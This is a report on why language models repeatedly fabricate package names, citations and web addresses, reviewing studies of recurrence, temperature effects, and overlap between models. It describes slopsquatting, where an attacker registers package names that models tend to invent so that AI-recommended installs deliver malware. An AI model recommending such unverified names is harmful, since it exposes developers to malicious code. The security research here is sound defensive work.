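# Why language models fabricate the same names, citations and web addresses again and again

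## How a language model comes to write a name that does not exist

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do the coding tools that many programmers now use. These models sometimes write the names of things that do not exist, such as a software package nobody has published, a paper nobody wrote, a web address that leads nowhere, or a person who never lived. Researchers usually call such errors "hallucination", a broad word for fluent falsehoods. This report covers a narrower category, the fabricated identifier. An identifier is a string meant to refer to one existing thing. It is fabricated if a model writes it and it refers to nothing, or to something other than what the model's text describes.

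Many fabricated identifiers appear more than once. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from four companies the same 40,000 or so programming questions and found 104 package names that all five had made up. A package is reusable software that a programmer installs from a public registry, usually with one command, and almost anyone may register an unused name. A fabricated name is of little use to an attacker unless models repeat it. Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, describe a possible attack using the invented package `securehashlib`. An attacker who notices that models recommend it could register the name and upload code that appears to protect passwords but sends them elsewhere.

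### Why identifiers are a hard case

An identifier fails if one letter is wrong, whereas a sentence about photosynthesis can have a wrong word and stay mostly true. Changing one letter of a package name produces a name that is either unregistered or belongs to another package. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 are a single edit away from a registered one. PyPI, the Python registry, does ignore capitals and treat hyphens, underscores and periods alike, so `friendly-bard`, `Friendly_Bard` and `friendly.bard` all count as the same name under the rules in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization*.

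The digital object identifier, or DOI, which publishers attach to papers, is even harder to get right. It consists of a prefix that begins with 10 and a suffix that the publisher chooses freely, as in 10.1000/123456. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* calls the result an "opaque string", from which a reader can infer nothing about the paper. By design, DOIs have no check digits, the extra digits that let a computer catch a miscopied number, so a false DOI can look as valid as a real one.

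The form, on the other hand, is easy to learn. A citation has authors, a year and a title; a web address has a domain and a path; a Python package often has a name that starts with "py". *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a weather-forecasting centre, the model listed the real packages `cffi` and `iris` alongside `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist. It could produce some valid names but failed to separate them from plausible invented ones.

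In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked models for references from a fixed span of years. Almost every reference carried a year inside the span, but the share that they could match to a real paper fell, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 23.5% to 1.9%. Even when the cited paper is real, models are least accurate on the part of the reference that follows no pattern. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which the title was consistently the most accurate field and the DOI the least.

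Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PackMonitor* that a package registry is a finite list, so whether a package name exists has a definite answer at any given moment. Web addresses and people's names are harder to check, because pages vanish and no registry lists every person.

### One token at a time

A model writes a name in pieces called tokens, each of them a short word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step it computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. The probability of a whole name is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

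P(name) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

No step in this loop checks whether the name exists. An unregistered name can be highly probable if each token is likely to follow the ones before it. Liu and colleagues give the example of Protocol Buffers, a Google data format. Python programmers load it in their code as `google.protobuf`. Because that string appears in real programs, a model may tell the user to install `google-protobuf`, which is not on the list of valid Python packages.

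How the software picks a token depends on a setting called temperature, written T. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A small temperature T widens the differences between scores, and a large T narrows them. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.453 at T = 2, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.869 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers that setting usually picks the top token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

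A lower temperature sometimes makes a model more truthful, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose a registry holds three packages for reading tide tables, `tide-parser`, `sea-reader` and `ocean-reader`, and a user asks a model for such a package. The model writes the name as two tokens. At T = 1 it gives the first token a probability of 0.5 for "tide", 0.3 for "sea" and 0.2 for "ocean". The ending "reader" is common, so it gets 0.6 after "tide", 0.8 after "sea" and 0.9 after "ocean", and "parser" gets the rest. The most probable name is then `tide-reader`, at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The registry has no package with that name, and lowering the temperature makes the model write it more often.

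The figures for another temperature, T, come from raising each token's probability to the power 1/T, rescaling so that the options at each step sum to one, and multiplying as before.

| Name | In the registry? | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tide-reader` | no | 0.229 | 0.300 | 0.455 | 1 |
| `sea-reader` | yes | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0 |
| `tide-parser` | yes | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0 |
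| `ocean-reader` | yes | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.104 | 0 |
| `sea-parser` | no | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0 |
| `ocean-parser` | no | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0 |
| All fabricated names | | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.471 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 nearly eliminates `sea-parser` and `ocean-parser`, which were slips. It also doubles the frequency of `tide-reader`, a made-up name that combines two popular parts, and at zero the model writes only that name. On a prompt where a real name is the most likely, lowering the temperature would have reduced fabrication. The effect of temperature on the total rate of fabrication therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

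Real models show both effects. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 and early 2024 and found that the total rate of false packages rose with temperature in every one, though for OpenAI's models the rise was steep only above T = 1. They also tried discarding improbable tokens before each pick. This should have cut the rate if most false names came from unlucky draws, but the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. They inferred that greedy decoding would still produce invented packages. Zhao and colleagues provide direct evidence for citations, because they ran every test at temperature zero. With no special constraint on the request, between 16% (Claude Sonnet) and 44% (Qwen 2.5-14B) of the references had no adequate match in two large scholarly databases, and roughly half or more of the rest stayed unresolved. Greedy decoding removes chance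 from the output, but choosing the most probable token at each step does not necessarily produce the most probable complete reference.

A model can assign high probability to a false answer even when it has the knowledge to give the right one. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the false answers models gave despite having the relevant knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some such high-certainty errors recur across different settings, which random noise would not produce.

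### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real continuations more probable. The model can learn what references look like from every reference list in the corpus, but it can learn a particular DOI only where that DOI occurs, which may be once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of training leads to false statements even when the corpus has no errors, wherever no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Their standard example is birthdays, and DOIs look like a similar case.

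Post-training comes next and shapes how the model follows instructions, what tone it takes and when it declines to answer. It is the natural stage for teaching abstention, saying "I don't know" or leaving the identifier out instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with one chance in a hundred of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while an abstention earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model to score well on such tests will tend to get a model that guesses.

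### Names that the user supplies

A false name can also come from the question. Krishna and colleagues call a package hallucination "natural" when the model produces the name itself in answer to an ordinary request, for example by suggesting `tide-reader` to someone who wants to read tide tables. They call it "induced" when the request already mentions a package that does not exist and the model goes along with it, for example by writing code that uses `tide-reader` because the user asked for it. In their tests, induced cases occurred at nearly double the natural rate, though from far fewer attempts.

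Whether a model accepts a false name depends heavily on how the user asks. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 false terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those with no match in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. Six models accepted the false name in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The average covers a wide range, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

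Investigators need to count induced fabrications separately from names the model invents itself. An induced fabrication is evidence about whether a model challenges a name, but it reveals very little about which names the model would invent. If a hundred users copy `tide-reader` from the same bad tutorial into their prompts, the name will recur in a hundred answers because of the tutorial. A name the model invented can also become an induced fabrication later, since a user may paste code from one conversation into the next.

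### Three kinds of recurrence

The same fabricated identifier can appear in repeated runs of one prompt, across different prompts, or across different models, and each kind of repetition needs its own explanation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar models' answers to open-ended questions are, looks at repetition at the same three levels.

A peaked distribution is enough to make a model repeat a name across runs. In the toy case at T = 0.5, `tide-reader` would appear in four or five runs out of ten. Many fabrications lack such a peak. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. False package names often recur more consistently. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced a false package, many of the false names came back every time. Reruns at temperature zero can't show whether a distribution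 is peaked, because greedy decoding is almost guaranteed to repeat its output. The test also requires the model's full input to stay the same between runs. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, that input may include retrieved documents, stored memory and hidden instructions, any of which can change while the user's words stay the same.

A name's high probability under one prompt does not explain why it recurs under others, because the model computes a new distribution for each prompt. If `tide-reader` also appears in answers about harbour depths and surf forecasts, the wording of the first question cannot be the reason. Something in the model must make the name likely under all of these prompts, perhaps an association between the subject and the parts of the name, or perhaps training text that contained the false name.

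Models from different companies have separately trained weights, so when they fabricate the same name, the cause must be something they share. Their fabrications do not always match. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama produced three different false titles. Churilov suggests two sources for the package names that all five models invent. One is the public text that companies collect, which is largely the same and includes tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The other is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, `@ember/service` is a real module that ships inside the main package of the Ember web framework, but models present it as something to install separately. For the two models that overlapped most, Churilov could not tell whether the overlap came from shared data or from similar habits that each model developed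 separately.

The models also share a prompt, which makes it harder to measure how alike they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and that much of the sameness it measured comes from answering the same question. Some of the effect remained under their stricter comparison. The same caution applies to names. Five models asked about tide tables will all lean towards "tide", so overlap between models is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what the question alone would produce.

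Someone trying to remove a recurring fabrication from a model should therefore first measure which kind of recurrence it is, then look for the cause. The cause could be association between familiar parts, a memory too small to hold every real name, training that favoured one answer, or a failure of the internal signals that mark a name as unfamiliar. Several of these can produce the same false name, so the next step is to find tests that distinguish them. Training should come after those tests, because a remedy for the wrong cause may only replace `tide-reader` with `tide-loader`. The last step is to check the trained model on identifiers that were not in that training, including real ones, because a model can avoid fabricating packages by refusing to name any.

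## Measuring recurrence in fabricated package names

Package names are the easiest identifiers to study in bulk, because a researcher can extract thousands of them from a model's answers and look each one up in a registry. The baseline study is *We Have a Package for You!*, which covers models from 2023 and early 2024. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python prompts, and 14 of them also on JavaScript prompts, collecting 576,000 code samples. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The rest were coding requests that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

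Code does not always show which package it needs, because a Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it. Programmers install the image library Pillow, for example, but load it with `import PIL`. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They read any install commands in the answers, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it separately which packages would help with the original request. They then compared every name with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

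The models named a package 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were fabricated. The fabrication rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open models. The fabricated mentions included 205,474 different names, so each name appeared about twice on average. That average could result from random errors, or from a few names that recur constantly among many that appear once. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires running the same prompts again.

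### Rerunning the same prompt

Spracklen and colleagues tested repetition by taking 500 prompts that had already produced a false package name, running each one ten more times, and counting how often the same name reappeared. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, CodeLlama and DeepSeek. The name reappeared in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. It reappeared more than once in 58% of cases, which leaves 3% where it reappeared exactly once and 15% where it reappeared two to nine times.

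Suppose every false name had the same probability p of appearing in a rerun, independently of the other reruns. The chance of a name appearing in all ten reruns would be p¹⁰. Setting p¹⁰ = 0.43 gives p ≈ 0.92. But a name with that probability would almost never be absent from all ten, because (1 − 0.92)¹⁰ is close to zero.

| Times the name returned in ten reruns | Observed | Expected if every name had p ≈ 0.92 |
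|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | about 1 in 80 billion |
| 1 | 3% | about 1 in 700 million |
| 2 to 9 | 15% | 57% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% |

False names must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. Two groups are enough to reproduce the observed column if 58% of the names have a recurrence probability of 0.97 and the other 42% have a probability of 0.008. These values are only an illustration, and the good fit proves little because this two-group model has three adjustable numbers and the column has only three independent percentages. A continuous spread of probabilities, with most names near 0 or near 1, would also fit.

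This sample also overrepresents persistent names compared with all the false names a model could write. The researchers only reran prompts that had already failed, and a name that appears in 97% of runs is far more likely to show up in a first pass than one that appears in 0.8%. Correcting for this in the two-group model gives roughly 90 rare names for every persistent one, though the exact ratio is uncertain because it depends heavily on how the published percentages were rounded. Persistent names are still clearly a small minority of the names a model might invent, even though they make up more than half of those found in a single pass.

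The temperature settings may have exaggerated how persistently false names recurred. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the two questions about packages at 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.01. The paper gives no separate temperature for the repetition test. If that test used the same settings, a false name produced by asking about the original request would return nearly every time, while one produced by asking about the code could disappear whenever the model wrote different code. Some of the gap between the persistent and the rare names may therefore come from how the researchers collected them. Anyone repeating the test should record which question produced each name and use the temperature that real users get.

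Higher temperatures raised the total fabrication rate. At T = 2 it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, and at the highest settings, up to T = 5, the open models wrote more false names than real ones. This is consistent with the two groups, because a higher temperature makes the rare names more likely to appear.

### What the false names look like

Most false Python package names appear to differ too much from real ones to be simple misspellings that a developer could catch with a spell-checker. Spracklen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 false names to the nearest real one. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. They found that 13.4% of the false names were one or two edits from a real package, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or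 more.

Press accounts often present these bands as causes. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a news report in Chinese, states that 38% of false names join two real ones, 13% are misspellings and 51% are pure inventions. The paper makes no such division, and the figures add up to 102%. The 51% may even describe names that are close to real ones, since 51.3% of the false names are within five edits of a real package.

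Edit distance cannot show how a model arrived at a name. For example, `react-codeshift`, which a security researcher registered in January 2026, combines `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`. It is five edits from the first and six from the second. Joining longer names would easily produce a distance of ten, and an investigator relying on distance would class the result as pure invention. A short name that the model made up from nothing may be one edit from some obscure package. To find out whether a model joins real names, an investigator has to look for parts of those names in the fabricated ones.

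Spracklen and colleagues also checked whether the fabricated Python names matched real packages in other registries. They found that 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Some of the JavaScript matches are probably coincidences, because npm had 5.1 million packages at the time and PyPI had 573,000, which gave an invented name many more chances to match something on npm. The 8.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of names copied exactly from JavaScript.

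The models might also have been reproducing the names of real packages that had since been removed. The researchers listed 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. Only 133 of the false names, or 0.17%, matched a package on that list, so removed packages explain almost none of the fabrication in that study.

### Names that several models share

In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model. Even models from the same family, such as the four versions of CodeLlama, mostly invented different names. Spracklen and colleagues concluded that false names are generally specific to a model. But some of this result is due to rarity, because a name that appears only once in the data can only belong to one model. Names appeared about twice on average, and many appeared only once.

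Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers in total. The figures here come from version 4 of the paper (November 2026), which replaces all earlier versions. In that version, the number of names that all five models invented was corrected from 127, a figure that had been widely repeated, to 104.

| Model | False share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one false name |
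|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined many prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is now level with the commercial ones. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average false share of 47.9% for a small Qwen model and 27.6% for a larger one. Churilov's rates may be too low for new requests, since the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

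Churilov compared two models' false names using the Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.219 over all pairs and ranged from 0.173 to 0.342. For two lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.219 means that about 36% of the names on each list are also on the other. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 of their 1,005 distinct false names, which is about half the average length of their two lists.

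These overlaps between models need to be compared with how often a single model repeats its own false names. In the 2024 repetition test, an average rerun reproduced between 46% and 57% of the original false names. Two lists of equal length with that much in common have a Jaccard similarity between 0.30 and 0.40. The lists from DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap about as much as the older models' lists did between reruns. The comparison is rough because it uses models of different ages and because the newer lists pool names from 40,000 prompts, which gives a name more chances to reappear than rerunning a single prompt does. A better test would run each of the five models twice and compare the overlap within a model to the overlap between models.

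The 104 names that all five models invented make up only 4.6% of the 2,282 distinct false names in the study, but 42% of the false mentions (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each shared name appeared 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice. Some of this contrast follows from the definition, since a name invented by five models must have at least five mentions, but 26 is well above that minimum. Because each model saw each prompt only once, most of these repeats must come from different prompts. Counting only distinct names therefore makes fabrication look specific to each model, even though a small shared set accounts for many of the false mentions.

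The shared names also resemble real ones more closely than the false names of 2024 did. Of the 104, 54 are one edit from a registered package, and those 54 account for 1,571 of the mentions. Churilov earlier counted names within two edits but dropped that measure because it matched 81 of the 104 and meant little in registries with millions of entries. The one-edit count has the same problem to a lesser degree. To interpret it, a researcher would need to know how many plausible but unregistered names of the same length are also one edit from a real package.

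Churilov's two proposed causes, shared training text and naming conventions that models apply too widely, remain untested. The overlap figures count against a simple version of the shared-text explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and presumably share much of their training data, yet their similarity of 0.176 is almost the lowest of any pair. The highest similarity is between models from two different companies, so having the same developer is neither necessary nor sufficient for high overlap.

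Churilov also argues that post-training at one company will not remove the shared names, because their causes affect every company. That is true of the industry as a whole, but a single developer could still train its own model to stop writing them.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that false code repository addresses, like fabricated package names, recur across different models and prompts.

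### When a checking error looks like agreement

The fall from 127 shared names to 104 shows that measurement errors can make names seem to recur more than they do. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which missed anything registered later. They also treated the module names in `import` statements as package names, so a model that wrote a correct `import` statement could appear to have invented a package if no listed package had the same name as the module.

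For version 4, Churilov checked every candidate against the live registries in November 2026. A name counted as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted the name as fabricated if someone had registered it after the answer. Every model's fabrication rate fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's false mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and correct import names accounted for 189 of the difference.

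The import error did the most harm to the list of Python names that all five models seemed to have invented. It affected 54 of the 2,299 candidate names for Python (2.3%), but 26 of the 121 names on the shared list (21%). Competent models agree on correct code, so if the checker marks a correct name as false, it will do so for all of them. An investigator who finds a false name in every model should first confirm that the name is false.

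A registry lookup can also miss errors, because a name may exist and still refer to the wrong package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier that looks for signs of a suspicious package, such as a missing link to its source code. Of the 179 names they flagged, 90 were already on PyPI, and they interpret these as lookalikes that a lookup alone would miss. However, 36 of those 90 flags were for `pil`, which is probably the correct import name for Pillow. Their result supports the general warning but does not give a reliable estimate of how often the problem occurs.

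### Slopsquatting

Security researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for the attack described in the previous section, in which someone registers a name that models tend to invent. The word combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering likely misspellings. If an attacker registered a name that all five of Churilov's models invent, the attack could reach users of several companies' models at once.

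The list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which allowed Churilov to measure how often people register such names. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication, since it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

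These registrations also complicate measurement. Once someone registers a fabricated name, a later study that relies on a simple lookup will count it as real, and the fabrication rate will appear to fall even if the model has not changed. Researchers who want to compare results over time need to record the date of every answer and every lookup.

### Borrowed names in Rust

Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, gives some evidence about where shared names come from. Its packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models and extracted 48,494 references to crates from the code. About 22% were false. Most of these would cause a failed build rather than an unsafe download, because they appeared in the program text and Rust downloads a crate only if a separate file lists it.

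Around 45% of the false references were names of real modules in Rust's standard library. A model might leave the `std` out of `std::thread`, for instance, so that the code seems to refer to an outside crate. These mistakes overlapped far more between models than the rest did, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44 for the module names and 0.16 for other false names.

This difference fits Churilov's suggestion that training on shared text leads models to make the same errors. The standard modules presumably appear many times in every model's training data, so all the models have learned the parts of the mistake equally well. Names without a common source vary more from model to model. The tasks may also explain some of the agreement, because any program that runs several threads will lead a model towards the same module.

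Among the other false names, Zheng and colleagues judged that 38.9% of those appearing more than ten times came from another programming language or platform, such as Python or Windows. This is far above the 8.7% of false Python names that matched JavaScript packages, but the Python study counted exact matches among all its false names, while the Rust study applied a looser criterion to frequent names only. Frequent false names may come from other languages or platforms more often than rare ones do, but testing that would require applying one criterion to both groups.

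The Rust names also seem closer to real ones, with 86% within five edits, compared with 51% in the Python study. The units again differ, because the Rust figure counts every mention and the Python figure counts each name once. A few near misses repeated hundreds of times would raise the Rust figure but barely affect the Python one.

The Rust study also shows signs of a checking error. Five of its ten most frequent false names are ordinary Rust type names with an extra "t" at the front, and together they account for 1,348 mentions. The extraction software probably failed to remove a tab character, which programs often write as a backslash followed by "t". If the models never wrote those names, the study overstates both the rate of fabrication and the number of near misses.

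Temperature had no significant effect in Rust. The rate for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% from T = 0 to T = 5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the amount of Rust in the training data matters more than the settings. Persistent mistakes about modules could also keep the rate steady. The flat result is still surprising, because a token that was 100 times as likely as its rival at T = 1 is only 2.5 times as likely at T = 5, which should damage the code as a whole. Another sampling limit may have weakened the effect of temperature.

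### Do newer models mostly make one-off errors?

By contrast, *WildCode Revisited*, by Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, found that most fabricated names appeared only once. The paper, an extended version of a November 2025 conference paper, examined real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which 210 of the 285 false Python modules appeared only once. The researchers then gave some of the same users' prompts to five newer open-weight models, and all 21 false JavaScript packages in the new answers appeared only once. They concluded that newer models make fewer such errors, and that these models invent one-off names rather than converging on the same one.

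The evidence for this is thin. For JavaScript, the share of distinct packages that were false rose, from 21 of 606 in the old conversations to 21 of 325 in the new answers. For Python, the paper reports 47 false modules but also states that 132 of them appeared only once, which is impossible. The prompts were also unusual, because the researchers chose those that had originally led to insecure code.

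Above all, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' sample was too small to reveal much recurrence. It included 237 JavaScript prompts, so five models answering each one once would produce 1,185 answers. In Churilov's data, the 16 shared JavaScript names appeared 209 times in about 100,000 answers. At that rate, 1,185 answers would contain two or three mentions of those names, and probably no name would appear twice. The lack of repeats in the smaller sample is therefore compatible with the recurrence Churilov found.

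The same arithmetic gives a minimum size for a useful test. In Churilov's study, the average shared Python name appeared about once in 3,500 answers. With a similar range of prompts, a researcher would need about 7,000 answers to expect to see such a name twice. Rerunning prompts that have already failed takes far fewer answers, but it measures only whether a name persists under those prompts, not how widely it recurs.

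## Measuring recurrence in fabricated citations and web addresses

A researcher can look up a package name in one registry, but no single list contains every publication. A citation also has several parts, any of which can be wrong, so two researchers may disagree about whether the same reference is fabricated. Both problems affect every estimate of how often false citations recur.

### How a false citation is put together

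False citations often contain real parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 article that does not exist. Like `tide-reader`, the reference is a plausible combination of parts. The journal was real, and two of the four authors' surnames belong to researchers who did publish together. The title began "RFM and CLV: Using", as the title of a real 2005 paper does, but the rest was different.

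A false citation can also combine a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. One reference gave a real title and the correct conference, but every author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the page it gave. Another had a real title, venue and DOI, but listed prominent researchers who had not written the paper.

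In other cases the title is fabricated but the link works. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a reference to a non-existent article on AI for language learning, with a link that opens a real paper about a language model called CANINE. A reader who only checks that the link works would accept the reference.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations to find out how common each pattern is. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found the citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from those accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari gave each citation a main category and a secondary one.

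| Category | Meaning | Main | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A valid identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
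| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but belongs to no paper | 1 | 63 |

Ansari's method assigned two categories to every citation, which guaranteed the result Ansari stresses, that all 100 citations combined several kinds of failure. The figure of 66 probably also overstates how many citations were pure inventions, because a total fabrication by definition has no valid identifier, yet Ansari reports that hijacked identifiers usually accompanied either total fabrication or partial corruption. The most useful number in the table is 33, the total for hijacked identifiers, because a checker that only tests whether an identifier works would pass all of those citations.

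Even models with web search mix up records. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of fields right but only 50.9% of references entirely right. Some errors affected one field, such as a page number. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong together, which suggests the model had supplied a different paper's record.

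### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a large test of repeated citations. Naser tested ten small and mid-sized models from six developers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. He asked for at least eight papers on each topic, ran each request three times, and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. A model that could identify fewer than eight such papers could not follow both instructions.

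The audit collected 69,557 citations and compared them with three scholarly databases. Each citation received a score out of 100 for its best match: up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted a score of 80 or more as real and anything lower as hallucinated. The table also gives the rates for a more lenient threshold of 65.

| Model | False, threshold 80 | False, threshold 65 |
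|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Of the citations that Naser counted as false, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and most of these probably refer to real papers. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations from this band, it classified 71 as genuine. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall false rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The audit can also count false citations as real, because a citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80, which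 is enough to pass.

Naser also sorted the false citations by how closely they resembled an indexed work, and only 6.0% showed no detectable resemblance. Ansari's figure for total fabrication was 66%, but the two studies measured different things. Naser's software searched huge databases for the nearest match, and an invented title made of common technical words will usually resemble something in them. Ansari started from citations that GPTZero's staff had already confirmed as probable hallucinations, which excludes most near misses.

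How often a model fabricates one kind of identifier does not predict how often it fabricates another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest false rate in this audit at the strict threshold, but the lowest share of false package mentions among the five models Churilov tested. Its false rate in this audit was also higher than that of its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5, at both thresholds, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower false rate than GPT-4o-mini.

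At the strict threshold, the false rate also varied by subject, from 26.6% for AI to 50.1% for structural engineering, a field that publishes mostly in subscription journals. Every model was less accurate when asked for recent papers. The false rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent" advances from 2020 to 2025 and 55.0% for what Naser calls "seminal" requests, which asked for the most influential papers on a topic. The gap ranged from 12 points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Naser attributes it to newer papers appearing in fewer training documents, or appearing after training ended.

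Both of those rates are well above the overall 41.7%, which is impossible if all three cover the same citations. The likely reason is that some prompts gave the model a list of papers and asked it to choose five. Excluding the control prompts, the audit has 12,120 responses. Ten models, 101 topics, two wordings and three runs account for only 6,060 of them, so about half presumably came from prompts that supplied a list. Copying a title from a list is much easier than remembering one, so the rates in the table probably understate how often these models fabricate from memory.

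The control prompts produced no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but these prompts told the models not to cite anything. A better control would ask about the same topics without mentioning references.

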